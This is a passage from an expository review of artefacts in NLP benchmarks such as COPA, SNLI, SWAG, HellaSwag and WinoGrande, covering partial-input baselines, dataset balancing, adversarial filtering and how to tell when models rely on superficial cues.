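| SQuAD 2.0 | Questions about a passage | 63.1 | 98.0 | 98.2 |

On MNLI, both models kept about a third of their answers when given a new premise unrelated to the hypothesis. On QQP, a model could also do well from one part of the input alone, but the models trained on both parts changed nearly every answer when one part was replaced. Elazar and colleagues concluded that reliance on artefacts depends mainly on the data and that a strong partial-input baseline is a poor indicator of that reliance.

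They give SQuAD as another example of a strong baseline with an attentive model, but that case is weaker than it looks. The question-only RoBERTa-large scored 96.5%, while the full model scored 84.9%, and a model can't normally do better with less information. The question-only model got a random passage with the right answer inserted at a random place, so it may have scored higher by learning to spot the phrase that didn't belong.

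The larger version of a model often had lower attentiveness on MNLI. Attentiveness fell from 74.6% to 64.3% for BERT and from 73.4% to 69.8% for RoBERTa, although both became more accurate. When GPT-3's prompt included more worked examples, its accuracy on MNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. A model's accuracy can therefore rise while it uses the premise less, as Niven and Kao had suspected from their argument test.

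This study and Srikanth and Rudinger's hardly disagree, though they seem to. They share no dataset, because Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI, where random pairs of photo captions are too often related. Their figures for RoBERTa-base are almost identical, at 73% for the edited SNLI examples and 73.4% for MNLI, though the percentages measure different things. Srikanth and Rudinger emphasised the nearly three quarters of cases where the model followed the context, while Elazar and colleagues emphasised the rest.

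Random swaps are also an easier test than careful edits. A model can detect that a sentence about pandas doesn't match one about a retailer just by checking for shared words, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that did only this would score almost perfectly. So 100% attentiveness shows that a model uses both parts, but not that it reasons about them. The low score on PAWS may have a different cause. The sentences in each PAWS training pair have nearly the same words, so two unrelated sentences are unlike anything the model was trained on.

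COPA has no "unrelated" answer for a model to switch to, but its mirrored questions serve the same purpose as Srikanth and Rudinger's edits. RoBERTa's 81.7% on the original and mirrored questions together is therefore much better evidence about whether it uses the premise than the 59.6% scored from the answers alone.

Researchers can also do the reverse and change the cue while leaving the evidence alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes this for models that look for errors in records of other systems' work. The researchers move one cue within a record but leave the error where it is, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. For COPA, this would mean adding or removing a word like "a" in an answer without making the answer any more or less plausible. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other, since it may rely on the premise in most cases and still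 be swayed by a particular word when the choice is close.

### When the baseline finds nothing

Conversely, a partial-input baseline at chance doesn't show that a dataset is free of artefacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets to demonstrate this. In the simplest one, they copied each SNLI hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a full model can get the answer from the premise.

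A premise-only baseline would find that trick at once, so they also hid the label in both parts. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination gave the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
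| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. Knowing only one code word therefore leaves all three labels equally likely:

P(label | A) = P(label | B) = 1/3

Both together determine the label. In the extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations. Both partial-input baselines then score at chance, but a full model can score 100% by memorising a table of nine entries, without learning anything about inference.

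Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which cut the errors by about 15%. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The hypothesis-only model chose entailment, while the model given the extra word correctly chose contradiction. The most similar training examples included several about children smiling at cameras.

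They call this an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That is debatable, because people tend to smile for photographs, and someone guessing from "camera" alone might also doubt that the boy was crying. The constructed datasets demonstrate the logical point without this problem.

The same caution applies to Balanced COPA, where an answer-only model has to guess but shortcuts between premises and answers remain.

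### Large models that answer from the choices alone

Newer language models can often pick the right answer without seeing the question, even though they weren't trained to. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer choices from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly academic subjects) and HellaSwag. The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models clearly beat a program that always chose the most common answer letter. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%.

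Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations.

The models may have seen the test questions in training and memorised which letter was right. To check, the researchers showed each question with four blank choices, with no choices, or with the right answer printed four times, so that only a remembered letter could help. The models rarely beat the baseline, and then only slightly. They probably hadn't memorised the letters, but they could still have remembered the text of the right answers.

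Without the question, a model may find some choices more believable than others, or it may compare them and, for example, pick the only even number. To separate the two, the researchers showed the models each choice on its own and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted k choices, including the right one, scored 1/k, as if it had guessed among them. It scored zero if it accepted only wrong choices, and 1/4 if it accepted none. On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they saw all the choices together, so they were probably comparing them. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this test did better with one choice at a time.

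A model may answer without the question by inferring it from the choices. To test this, the researchers asked models to write a question that fit the choices and then answer it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as with the choices alone, and in 11 of 12 cases it was higher than with a random question. The researchers also checked 50 cases where Llama 2 reached the right answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the choices answered the invented question, and about 18 of those questions meant the same as the real one. So Llama 2 recovered the real question in some of these cases, but not in most.

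Models that reason at length before answering seem to guess the question more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the complete questions, but in only 15 when they saw just the choices. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC without the questions. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning. When a model had guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real ARC question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. Written reasoning isn't always a true account of how a model reached its answer, although these models did mention cues that the researchers had planted.

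Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned this into a method for checking benchmarks. They count a question as having a shortcut only if strong models can answer it from the choices alone but fail to guess what it asked. For TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this cut the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. The method relies on another language model to judge whether the guessed question matches the original, and that model agreed with human judgements 82% of the time.

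A correct guess at the question may come from memory rather than reasoning, however. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the strongest of twelve models could reconstruct about 25% of the questions in medical benchmarks from the four choices. The paper used this test to check whether the models already knew the benchmarks, so it treated reconstruction as a possible sign of memorisation, whereas *BenchMarker* treats it as acceptable. It adds that easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. *BenchMarker* also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, which makes memory a real possibility there. Asking a model to reconstruct questions written after its training would help to separate memory from reasoning, because the model could not have memorised them.

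Little of this can explain RoBERTa's answer-only score on COPA. If the answer-only version scored each alternative separately, as the full model does, it could only rate some sentences as more likely to be right than others, without comparing the two alternatives or working out a question from them.

### Is a more plausible answer an artefact?

A model may prefer a sentence because certain words appear more often in COPA's right answers than in its wrong ones, which is clearly an artefact. It may also prefer a sentence because it describes a more common event, and that is harder to classify.

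Probability theory gives common events a legitimate role. For a premise p and two answers a₁ and a₂, Bayes' rule says

P(a₁ | p) / P(a₂ | p) = [ P(p | a₁) / P(p | a₂) ] · [ P(a₁) / P(a₂) ]

The first factor on the right compares how well the answers fit the premise. The second compares how likely the answers are in general, which an answer-only model could in principle learn. Good causal reasoning has to take the second factor into account too. If a street is wet, rain and a burst water main explain it about equally well, but rain is the better guess because it is more common.

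Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) similarly argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that readers should rely on everyday knowledge unless the text suggests otherwise. For example, a reader should assume that someone is happy to receive a gift, because people usually are. They also distinguish several meanings of "spurious correlation" in the literature. Researchers use the term for a pattern with no apparent reason behind it, a pattern that fails in other contexts, or any link between a single word and the right answer. The assumption about gifts has a good reason behind it but fails when the gift is unwelcome, so it is spurious in the second sense but not the first.

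For COPA, a preference for answers containing the word "a" is clearly spurious. A preference for common events is not an artefact if the skill being tested is judging which cause or effect is more plausible. But it can't be the whole skill, because it often gives the wrong answer. For example, people climb ladders far more often than they fall off them, but a man who loses his balance on a ladder is more likely to fall than to climb.

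Tamborrino and colleagues' RoBERTa, with no training on COPA, got 54.6% when it scored the answers alone. It could not have learned patterns specific to COPA from labelled examples, so its 4.6-point advantage over guessing must reflect what seems likely or natural in ordinary text. The model trained on COPA's answers got 59.6%, which is 9.6 points above guessing. Perhaps half of that advantage therefore comes from general plausibility and half from patterns specific to COPA.

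This is only a rough estimate, because 4.6 points on 500 questions is about twice the typical size of a chance deviation, and the two models may have got different questions right. Some wrong answers may also sound unnatural because their writers had to strain to invent them, which would be an artefact even if an untrained model can detect it. One check would be to give people the answers without the premises. If they also scored well above 50%, plausibility would probably explain much of the result.

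RoBERTa doesn't depend much on either source. It reached 80% with Tamborrino and colleagues' main method, which measures how well an answer predicts the premise. This is roughly the likelihood in Bayes' rule without the answer's prior probability. RoBERTa's overall score also didn't fall after training on Balanced COPA, where an answer's general plausibility doesn't help. Schwartz and Stanovsky worry that balancing discards useful knowledge, which may be true of other datasets, but on COPA the loss was too small to see.

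## Whether balancing or filtering a dataset removes its artefacts

Researchers can balance a dataset, or filter it by removing or replacing whatever is easy for a chosen model. Balancing reliably cancels the cues it targets but can leave combinations of cues intact, and filtering removes only what the chosen model can detect. Low scores on balanced or filtered datasets are also hard to interpret, because a model can score at chance even when it has learned something about the task.

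### Two balancing experiments with opposite designs

BERT fell to chance on the balanced argument test but lost only two points on COPA after balanced training. The two experiments were nearly opposite. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original arguments and tested it on balanced ones. (The caption of one results table describes the training set as balanced too, but the paper's text and the later erratum contradict this.) In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba and colleagues trained BERT on balanced questions and tested it on the original ones.

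Other researchers have tried some of the remaining combinations. Habernal and colleagues trained simpler networks on balanced arguments and tested them on the original ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ordinary COPA questions and tested it on balanced ones. Branco and colleagues used the balanced version of the argument test throughout *Shortcutted Commonsense* (2021).

| Training questions | Test questions | Argument test (%) | COPA (%) |
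| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | BERT 71.2 | BERT 76.5, RoBERTa 87.7 |
| Original | Balanced | BERT 50.5 | RoBERTa 81.7 |
| Balanced | Original | Simpler networks, about 50 | BERT 74.5, RoBERTa 89.0 |
| Balanced | Balanced | RoBERTa 81.5 | |

BERT's score collapses in one row of the table and holds up in another, but no row gives its score on both tests after balancing. The difference between the rows matters because a model can have learned something about the task and still score 50% on balanced questions.

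Take two questions with the same answers, A and B, where A is right in the first and B in the second. Let m₁ be the model's score for A minus its score for B in the first question, and m₂ the same difference in the second. Then define

d = ½ · (m₁ + m₂)  and  f = ½ · (m₁ − m₂)

Here d is the preference for A that stays the same in both questions, and f is how far changing the question moves the model towards the right answer. The model gets both questions right when m₁ = d + f is positive and m₂ = d − f is negative, which requires f > |d|. If f is positive but smaller than |d|, the model gets one right and one wrong.

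A score of 50% can therefore mean that BERT got nothing from the arguments, or that it got something but its preference for certain wordings was stronger. Balanced training weakens this preference, so even a little information from the content can decide the answer. BERT could have known equally much about both tasks and still failed Niven and Kao's argument test while passing Kavumba and colleagues' COPA test. The cues in the argument test were also much stronger than COPA's, so BERT was more likely to develop a strong preference for certain wordings there.

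BERT's 50.5% also hides a lopsided result. Half of the balanced test consists of the original questions, on which a typical run scored 71%. If BERT still scored 71% on those, it must have scored about 30% on the negated copies. A model that merely guessed on the copies would have scored about 61% overall. BERT apparently kept its original answer in most cases, as if the claim had not changed. (The 30% is approximate. Niven and Kao chose the final version of each run by its score on balanced questions, which may have lowered its score on the original half.)

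Insensitivity to negation, one of Kavumba and colleagues' two explanations, would produce the same pattern, with f close to zero. It would matter much less on COPA's mirrored questions, because their premises are newly written. However, Niven and Kao report in a footnote that BERT beats chance when its training set includes negated claims. They attribute this to cues that involve the claim and the warrant together, but a model can use those cues only if it is sensitive to negation.

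Kavumba and colleagues thought it more likely that the argument task is harder than COPA, which can be solved by association. RoBERTa's score of 81.5% on the balanced argument dataset seems to count against this, since people without special training scored about 80% on the original test. But RoBERTa may have reached that score without following the arguments.

### What RoBERTa needs from a balanced argument

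Branco and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-large on parts of the balanced argument questions. They did the same with CommonsenseQA, the harder science questions from ARC, and PIQA, which asks which of two solutions achieves a practical goal. The last column gives the partial score as a share of the complete score, after subtracting the score for guessing from both.

| Test | Guessing (%) | Complete question (%) | Part provided | Score on that part (%) | Share of the gain over guessing (%) |
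| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced arguments | 50 | 83.1 | Reason and warrants | 50.0 | 0 |
| Balanced arguments | 50 | 83.1 | Claim and warrants | 78.5 | 86 |
| PIQA | 50 | 79.5 | Solutions | 73.5 | 80 |
| ARC | 25 | 43.5 | Answers | 24.5 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 73.8 | Answers | 21.8 | 3 |

(The 83.1% is above the five-run average of 81.5%, so it probably comes from one of the better runs.)

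Balancing made the reason and warrants useless without the claim, as it is guaranteed to do. But the claim differs between the two versions of a question, and RoBERTa's score depended little on anything beyond the claim and warrants. Adding the reason raised its score by only 4.6 points, and raised the score of COMET(BART), a model with extra training on a collection of commonsense facts, by 1.3 points.

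A simple rule shows how a cue could survive the balancing. Suppose a program picks the warrant that contains "not" if the claim contains "not", and otherwise picks the one without it. In the Google question, both the claim and the right warrant contain "not". The copy removes "not" from the claim and makes the other warrant right, so the rule works again. Write c = 1 if the claim contains "not" and c = −1 if it doesn't, and define w in the same way for the right warrant. Negating the claim reverses both signs, which leaves the product unchanged:

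(−c) · (−w) = c · w

Balancing makes "not" in a warrant useless on its own, but a match between claim and warrant predicts the answer exactly as well as before. It is unknown whether RoBERTa used this rule. A model trained on the original arguments would have gained less from learning it, because "not" in the warrant was already a useful cue by itself.

Branco and colleagues treat the surviving shortcut as one that RoBERTa could learn and BERT could not. The comparison is unreliable because Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original claims, while Branco and colleagues apparently trained RoBERTa on balanced ones.

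Artefacts may not explain all of the 78.5% either. A sensible reader could often choose the right warrant without seeing the reason. For example, whether other search engines redirect to Google is directly relevant to whether Google is a harmful monopoly. Testing people on the claims and warrants alone would show how often this is possible. Either way, RoBERTa's high score is good evidence that it relates warrants to claims, but not that it follows the whole argument.

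PIQA raises the same difficulty. In one question, the goal is to filter water while camping. The right solution recommends using coffee filters "when outdoors", and the wrong one suggests a filter pitcher. The word "outdoors" partly reveals the goal. Chizhov and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 86.4% on PIQA and 77.1% without the goals. They did not fine-tune it on PIQA, so the second score probably doesn't come from patterns in PIQA's training questions. Language errors may help the model, since they appear in 34% of PIQA's wrong solutions and 13% of the right ones. But Gemma also scored 79.7% without the goals on the English part of Global PIQA, a manually corrected version in which the error rates are almost equal.

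Branco and colleagues searched for telltale words with Niven and Kao's measures, but found none common and predictive enough to explain the scores on partial inputs. Memorisation did not explain them either. None of the balanced argument questions overlapped with the pretraining texts that they searched, and dropping the 13% of PIQA questions that did overlap lowered RoBERTa's score by only 0.6 points. Because they found no simpler explanation, they concluded that the argument test probably contains complicated shortcuts, but nobody has identified any.

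They also attacked the trained models with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until a model changes its answer. In one ARC question, replacing "ability" with "capacity" in a wrong option changed the model's answer. RoBERTa's score fell from 83.1% to 47.6% on the arguments, from 79.5% to 30.6% on PIQA, from 43.5% to 15.7% on ARC and from 73.8% to 53.6% on CommonsenseQA.

These are worst-case results, because the program searches for swaps that make the model answer wrongly, so scores can fall far below chance. Longer texts give the program more words to try, so the better result on CommonsenseQA may partly reflect its short questions and answers. Branco and colleagues also allowed larger changes in meaning than an earlier study of such attacks had recommended. The attacks show that many of RoBERTa's choices were fragile, but they don't show that it used artefacts to make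 them.

### Filtering against a model

The creators of SWAG tried to keep artefacts out from the start. Their method, adversarial filtering, has six steps:

1. Take a description of a scene and its real next sentence, and generate many wrong endings with a language model.
2. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Train classifiers on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
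4. In the second part, replace the wrong endings that the classifiers spot easily with other generated endings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.
6. Ask people to remove generated endings that sound realistic, since those could be right answers.

SWAG was hard for the models of 2018, but BERT soon scored 86.7%. To find out why, *HellaSwag* retrained BERT on damaged versions of the dataset. Without the descriptions, BERT still chose the right ending out of four 74.8% of the time. When the descriptions were kept but the words of each ending were shuffled, its accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points. With no descriptions and shuffled endings, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on the complete questions.

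To find out why filtering had failed, they ran it again with BERT as the classifier. When SWAG's original language model wrote the wrong endings, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many endings they replaced. When GPT, a better language model, wrote them, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. Filtering can only choose among the endings that the generator writes, so if they all share a style that BERT can detect, replacing one with another doesn't make the wrong endings harder to identify.

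HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-large to filter them. It also added longer passages from the how-to website WikiHow. People scored 95.6% and BERT-large scored 47.3%. The new questions were also hard for models that had played no part in the filtering. One of them scored 33.3%, down from 59% on SWAG.

BERT's low score is still partly a product of the method, which kept wrong endings because BERT mistook them for real ones. Part of the apparent difficulty also came from "wrong" endings that were acceptable answers. On the video captions, filtering brought BERT down to 25.5%, but people scored only 60%. After people replaced the realistic endings over several rounds, the human score rose to 94% and BERT's to about 52%.

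The HellaSwag paper estimated that, without better algorithms, a model would need over 100,000 years of training on one graphics processor to reach human performance. Within two years, DeBERTa scored 93% on the dataset.

More recent models can detect flaws in the wrong endings that BERT missed. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all 10,042 validation questions and checked a sample against human judgements. Gemini marked language errors in the wrong endings of 69% of the questions, but in the right endings of only 24%. In 85% of the questions, at least one wrong ending was implausible, such as one recommending "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Another 8% of the questions had several right answers. All ten models tested without the descriptions answered the same 18% of the questions correctly.

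The smallest Llama 3.2 model also did better when the correct ending was the longest, getting 72% right compared with 59% otherwise. These results show that filtering against BERT in 2019 did not make HellaSwag a clean test for the models of 2025 and 2026, but they don't show that current models lack common sense.

### WinoGrande and its twin sentences

Sakaguchi and colleagues' 2019 dataset, WinoGrande, applies filtering to a different kind of question. It builds on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two versions are called twins and serve much the same purpose as COPA's mirrored questions. Paid online workers wrote WinoGrande's roughly 44,000 problems, which have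 a blank in place of the pronoun. Not all of these problems have a twin.

Its filter, AFLite, deletes questions and does not replace them. It first converts every question into a list of numbers with a version of RoBERTa that has had some training on the task. It then trains many simple linear classifiers, each on a random part of the dataset, and tests each of them on the rest. Every question i gets a score:

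predictability(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i

AFLite scores each question by how often linear classifiers that did not train on it answer it correctly. It deletes the questions with the highest scores and repeats this until few predictable ones remain. Because RoBERTa converts the questions to embeddings only once, AFLite takes much less compute than retraining a large model in every round. But a linear classifier can only find patterns that are easy to extract from those embeddings. Some questions may also be easy because RoBERTa has learned something relevant, and AFLite would delete those too.

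Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, tested how well this had worked. They gave a model credit only if it answered both twins correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. They also made two artefact baselines from incomplete sentences. One removed the two candidates ("doesn't fit into because it is too large"), and the other kept only the part with the pronoun ("because it is too large"). The table shows results for RoBERTa-large after training on WinoGrande.

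| Test | Single sentences (%) | Both twins right (%) | Both right, no candidates in the sentence (%) | Both right, pronoun part only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 89.7 | 79.4 | 40.4 | 33.9 |
| WinoGrande | 71.5 | 58.5 | 31.1 | 22.3 |

The Winograd Schema Challenge contains artefacts, even though experts wrote it to avoid them. In one problem, someone has broken both ankles and walks with crutches, and the solver must decide whether "they" will soon be unnecessary refers to the ankles or the crutches. Crutches are far more likely to be unnecessary, regardless of the rest of the sentence. WinoGrande did better on these checks, as it should after filtering. Its 31.1% comes from 284 pairs, so it is only a little over two standard errors above chance.

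RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole WinoGrande validation set but 71.5% on the sentences that have twins, so it must have scored about 84% on those without. Sentences without a twin may contain more artefacts, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, or they may just be easier.

### Chance-level results without training

Elazar and colleagues then tested models that had no training on WinoGrande. They replaced the pronoun with the right candidate and hid the word that distinguishes the twin sentences. The model had to choose between "large" and "small" in "because the trophy is too …", and again in "because the brown suitcase is too …". This format is probably no harder than the original, because a RoBERTa model trained on it got more pairs right than one trained in the usual way.

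They concluded that all the models performed at random on WinoGrande, but the rates at which the models got neither twin right do not look like guessing. These rates can be calculated from the single-sentence scores and the scores for complete pairs. The pair scores alone appear to support the conclusion, since even the best was below 25%.

| Model, no training on the task | Single sentences (%) | Both twins right (%) | Neither right (%) | Exactly one right (%) |
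| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| BERT-large | 55.6 | 12.5 | 1.4 | 86.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.9 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 84.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 58.7 | 20.8 | 3.5 | 75.7 |

In 85% of the pairs, RoBERTa chose the same word for both twins, for example "large" for both the trophy and the suitcase, and so got exactly one right. When it chose different words, it got both twins right more than four times as often as it got both wrong. All six models in the study got both twins right more often than they got both wrong.

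These models therefore had some relevant knowledge, but in most pairs a general preference for one word outweighed it (in the notation used for balanced pairs, f was usually smaller than d). Scoring by pairs is a good way to stop such a preference from inflating a score, but a pair score below 25% doesn't mean a model knows nothing.

On the Winograd Schema Challenge, untrained RoBERTa-large got both twins right in 47.8% of the pairs, and ALBERT did so in 57.6%. Elazar and colleagues give these scores less weight because the dataset has artefacts and many of its sentences are on the web. They suggest that some WinoGrande sentences are unnatural, such as one about buying "a steel property" and a wooden one, which could lower the score of a model that has learned only from ordinary text.

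Later models score far above chance on WinoGrande. In 2023, GPT-4 reached 87.5% with only a few solved examples in its prompt, while people score 94%. If every question had a twin, GPT-4 would have answered both correctly in at least 75% of the pairs. A model can evidently do well on WinoGrande without training on tens of thousands of its questions.

### Rewording WinoGrande

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep such scores when the wording changes. They rewrote WinoGrande's validation sentences so that the blank comes at the end, and removed 82 of the 1,267 questions as faulty. All ten models in their main experiment did worse on the rewritten sentences. For example, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 78% to 70%, and the largest OPT model fell from 69% to 58%.

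Memorisation probably doesn't explain the drop. The largest Pythia model still fell from 63% to 52%, even though its training data contained none of the validation questions. Gevers and colleagues suggest that the models rely on artefacts that AFLite no longer removes effectively.

But their experiment changed the scoring as well as the wording. For the original sentences, they inserted each candidate and measured the probability of the rest of the sentence, so both candidates were scored on the same words. For the new sentences, they measured the probability of the candidate itself at the end. This favours common or short candidates, whether or not they fit, and brings back the kind of general preference that lowered the untrained models' scores on the twins. Gevers and colleagues consider their scoring the better test but accept that it could explain the drop. Using one scoring method for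 both sets of sentences, where the models allow it, would help separate the effects of scoring and wording.

Scores on WinoGrande depend heavily on such choices. Gemma 2 27B has a published score of 83.7% but got only 66% in this study, even on the original wording.

Of the four benchmarks Chizhov and colleagues tested, WinoGrande was the only one where the answers alone didn't help a model choose correctly. When they removed the sentences, Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, about what guessing would score. But WinoGrande's answers are usually single words, so they contain little for a model to exploit. Any remaining artefacts would have to be in the sentences, where this check can't find them.

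### Should any single word predict the answer?

People can disagree about whether a particular word is an artefact. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict rule that would settle this. In a test of language understanding, they argue, no single feature should carry any information about the answer. If xᵢ means that word i is present and y is the answer, which can be 0 or 1, then

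p(y = 1 | xᵢ) = ½ for every i

"Amazing" usually signals a favourable film review, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or used sarcastically. A program that relies on the word has learned how reviewers tend to write rather than how words combine into meanings. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful for sorting real reviews, but their rule is for datasets that test understanding.

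They then show why people who write questions almost inevitably break the rule. Imagine that a writer thinks of examples without any bias, but discards a fraction r of those that contain a certain word and have the answer 0. For every example with the word and the answer 1, the writer keeps 1 − r examples with the answer 0, so

p(y = 1 | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 this is one half, and it approaches 1 as r grows. Collecting more examples from the same writer doesn't change it. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect. In a dataset where the word occurs n times, its link to an answer is statistically significant if the observed share is above

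½ + z / (2√n)

where z depends on how strict the test is. As n grows, this limit moves towards one half, and ever smaller biases cross it.

In COPA, which is a small dataset, the 57.5% productivity of "a" corresponds to an r of about 0.26. In a test of 1,000 words at the 1% level, z would be about 4.3, and that productivity would be significant only if "a" distinguished the answers in about 800 questions, rather than the actual 106. A dataset written with the same habits would need roughly 3,800 questions to contain that many, over seven times as many as COPA's training set. The answer-only RoBERTa nevertheless got 59.6% right, so a model may be able to combine many clues that are individually too weak to detect.

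Gardner and colleagues also examined both kinds of repair. They studied a subset of SNLI that other researchers had selected because its examples were neither clearly easy nor clearly hard for a model. The subset had far fewer significant words than a random sample of the same size, so filtering can remove weak cues as well as obvious ones. But filtering deletes whole examples because of one feature. In SNLI, "nobody" almost always signals a contradiction, and a strict filter could remove the word from the dataset.

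They prove, under strong assumptions, that small edits produce examples free of bias if an edit changes the right answer half of the time. Their data fit this loosely. In a set of yes-or-no questions where edits changed the answer a little under half of the time, most of the significant words disappeared. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the answer, the edited reviews had about as many significant words as the originals. Balanced COPA also reverses the answer every time, but it cancels the cues because it leaves the wording of the answers unchanged.

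### How much balance is too much?

Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that this kind of balance is both too weak and too strong. To show that it is too weak, they give a tiny training set of film reviews:

| Text | Opinion |
| --- | --- |
| very good | favourable |
| very bad | unfavourable |
| not good | unfavourable |
| not bad | favourable |

Each word appears once with each opinion, so the set satisfies Gardner and colleagues' rule. A model can still classify every example correctly by memorising the four word pairs, but it may then classify "not very good" as favourable because the phrase contains "very good". The claims and warrants of the argument test may have the same problem on a larger scale.

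Balancing pairs of words too would leave nothing to learn from this set, because each text is just one pair. It would mean adding copies of "very good" and "not bad" with unfavourable labels. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing combinations up to some intermediate length would remove every spurious pattern and keep every useful one.

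Filtering has a similar limit. The stronger the filtering model, the more of the real signal it can detect, and a filter that deleted everything a perfect model could predict would leave only questions without a predictable answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the history of these datasets as an arms race:

| Dataset | Best score at release (%) | Later score (%) | People (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
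| SWAG | 59 | 86 | 88 |
| HellaSwag | 47 | 93 | 96 |
| WinoGrande | 79 | 90 | 94 |

They take the later scores as a sign that larger models pick up subtler spurious patterns. The scores alone can't establish that, because a model that had learned more about everyday events would also improve. BERT's results on shuffled endings without descriptions are direct evidence of artefacts in SWAG, but the evidence for WinoGrande is much weaker.

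Schwartz and Stanovsky's concern that balancing discards useful everyday knowledge is a good reason not to balance everything in a training set. It is a weaker objection to balancing a test set, because testing a model doesn't change what it has learned. They also prefer large test sets to large training sets.

A test also only needs to balance the parts of a question that shouldn't determine the answer by themselves, not every combination of words. In COPA, those parts are the two alternatives without the premise, and mirrored questions already balance them. In the argument test, they arguably include the claim and the warrants without the reason. Balancing these would require new reasons that reverse the answer while the claim and both warrants stay the same. Such reasons might be hard to write, but a model couldn't score well on the resulting questions by matching warrants to claims.

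## What makes a pretrained model learn the task and not the cue

RoBERTa does use superficial cues, though probably less than BERT. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* left open why RoBERTa does not seem to rely on them even when they are available, a question that overstates the difference between the models. The most likely explanation for the difference is that pretraining made the relation between premise and answer easier for RoBERTa to use, so the cues helped it less. Some evidence for this comes from COPA, but most is from other tasks and applies to COPA only by analogy.

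### How large the difference is

Balanced training removes the reward for using cues in the answers. If it narrows the gap between a model's Easy and Hard scores, the reduction roughly estimates how much the cues contributed to the gap. The table gives this reduction for fully fine-tuned models and for frozen models with only a simple classifier trained on COPA.

| What learned from COPA | Balanced questions used | Narrowing for BERT-large (points) | Narrowing for RoBERTa-large (points) |
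| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 1,000 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Whole network | 500 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Classifier only | 1,000 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Classifier only | 500 | 12.0 | 5.7 |

In three of the four comparisons, RoBERTa's gap narrowed about half as much as BERT's. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 2 to 4 points, so this is only modest evidence that RoBERTa relied less on the cues.

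RoBERTa may have learned a weaker preference for cue words (a smaller d, in the notation used for balanced pairs), or a similar preference that the premise overrides more often (a larger f). Accuracy doesn't show which is true, but researchers could measure d and f directly by comparing a model's scores on original questions and their mirrored copies.

Simple classifiers trained on ordinary COPA with BERT and RoBERTa frozen did about equally well on Easy questions, but RoBERTa's scored eight points higher on Hard ones. This suggests that RoBERTa's pretraining had made more of the useful information available to a simple classifier.

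### Four candidate explanations

RoBERTa might rely less on cues than BERT because it trained on ten times as much text, had a different pretraining objective, or learned more about everyday events. It might also have used cues that the tests missed. Comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of the text or the objective because they differ in too many ways.

RoBERTa did better than BERT on COPA, even though it was pretrained without next-sentence prediction and received the premise and answer as one continuous text. Next-sentence prediction should have helped BERT, because it trained the same vector that the COPA classifier later reads. It may instead have hurt BERT, because it rewarded matching topics, but testing this would take two models that differ only in whether they were trained on it.

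In models other than BERT and RoBERTa, the kind of training can change which features a model uses. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with solved examples that fitted more than one rule. On two tasks with pairs of texts, the base version tended to follow shallow features, such as words the two texts shared. The version further trained to follow instructions tended to follow the intended meaning, perhaps because that training had included similar tasks.

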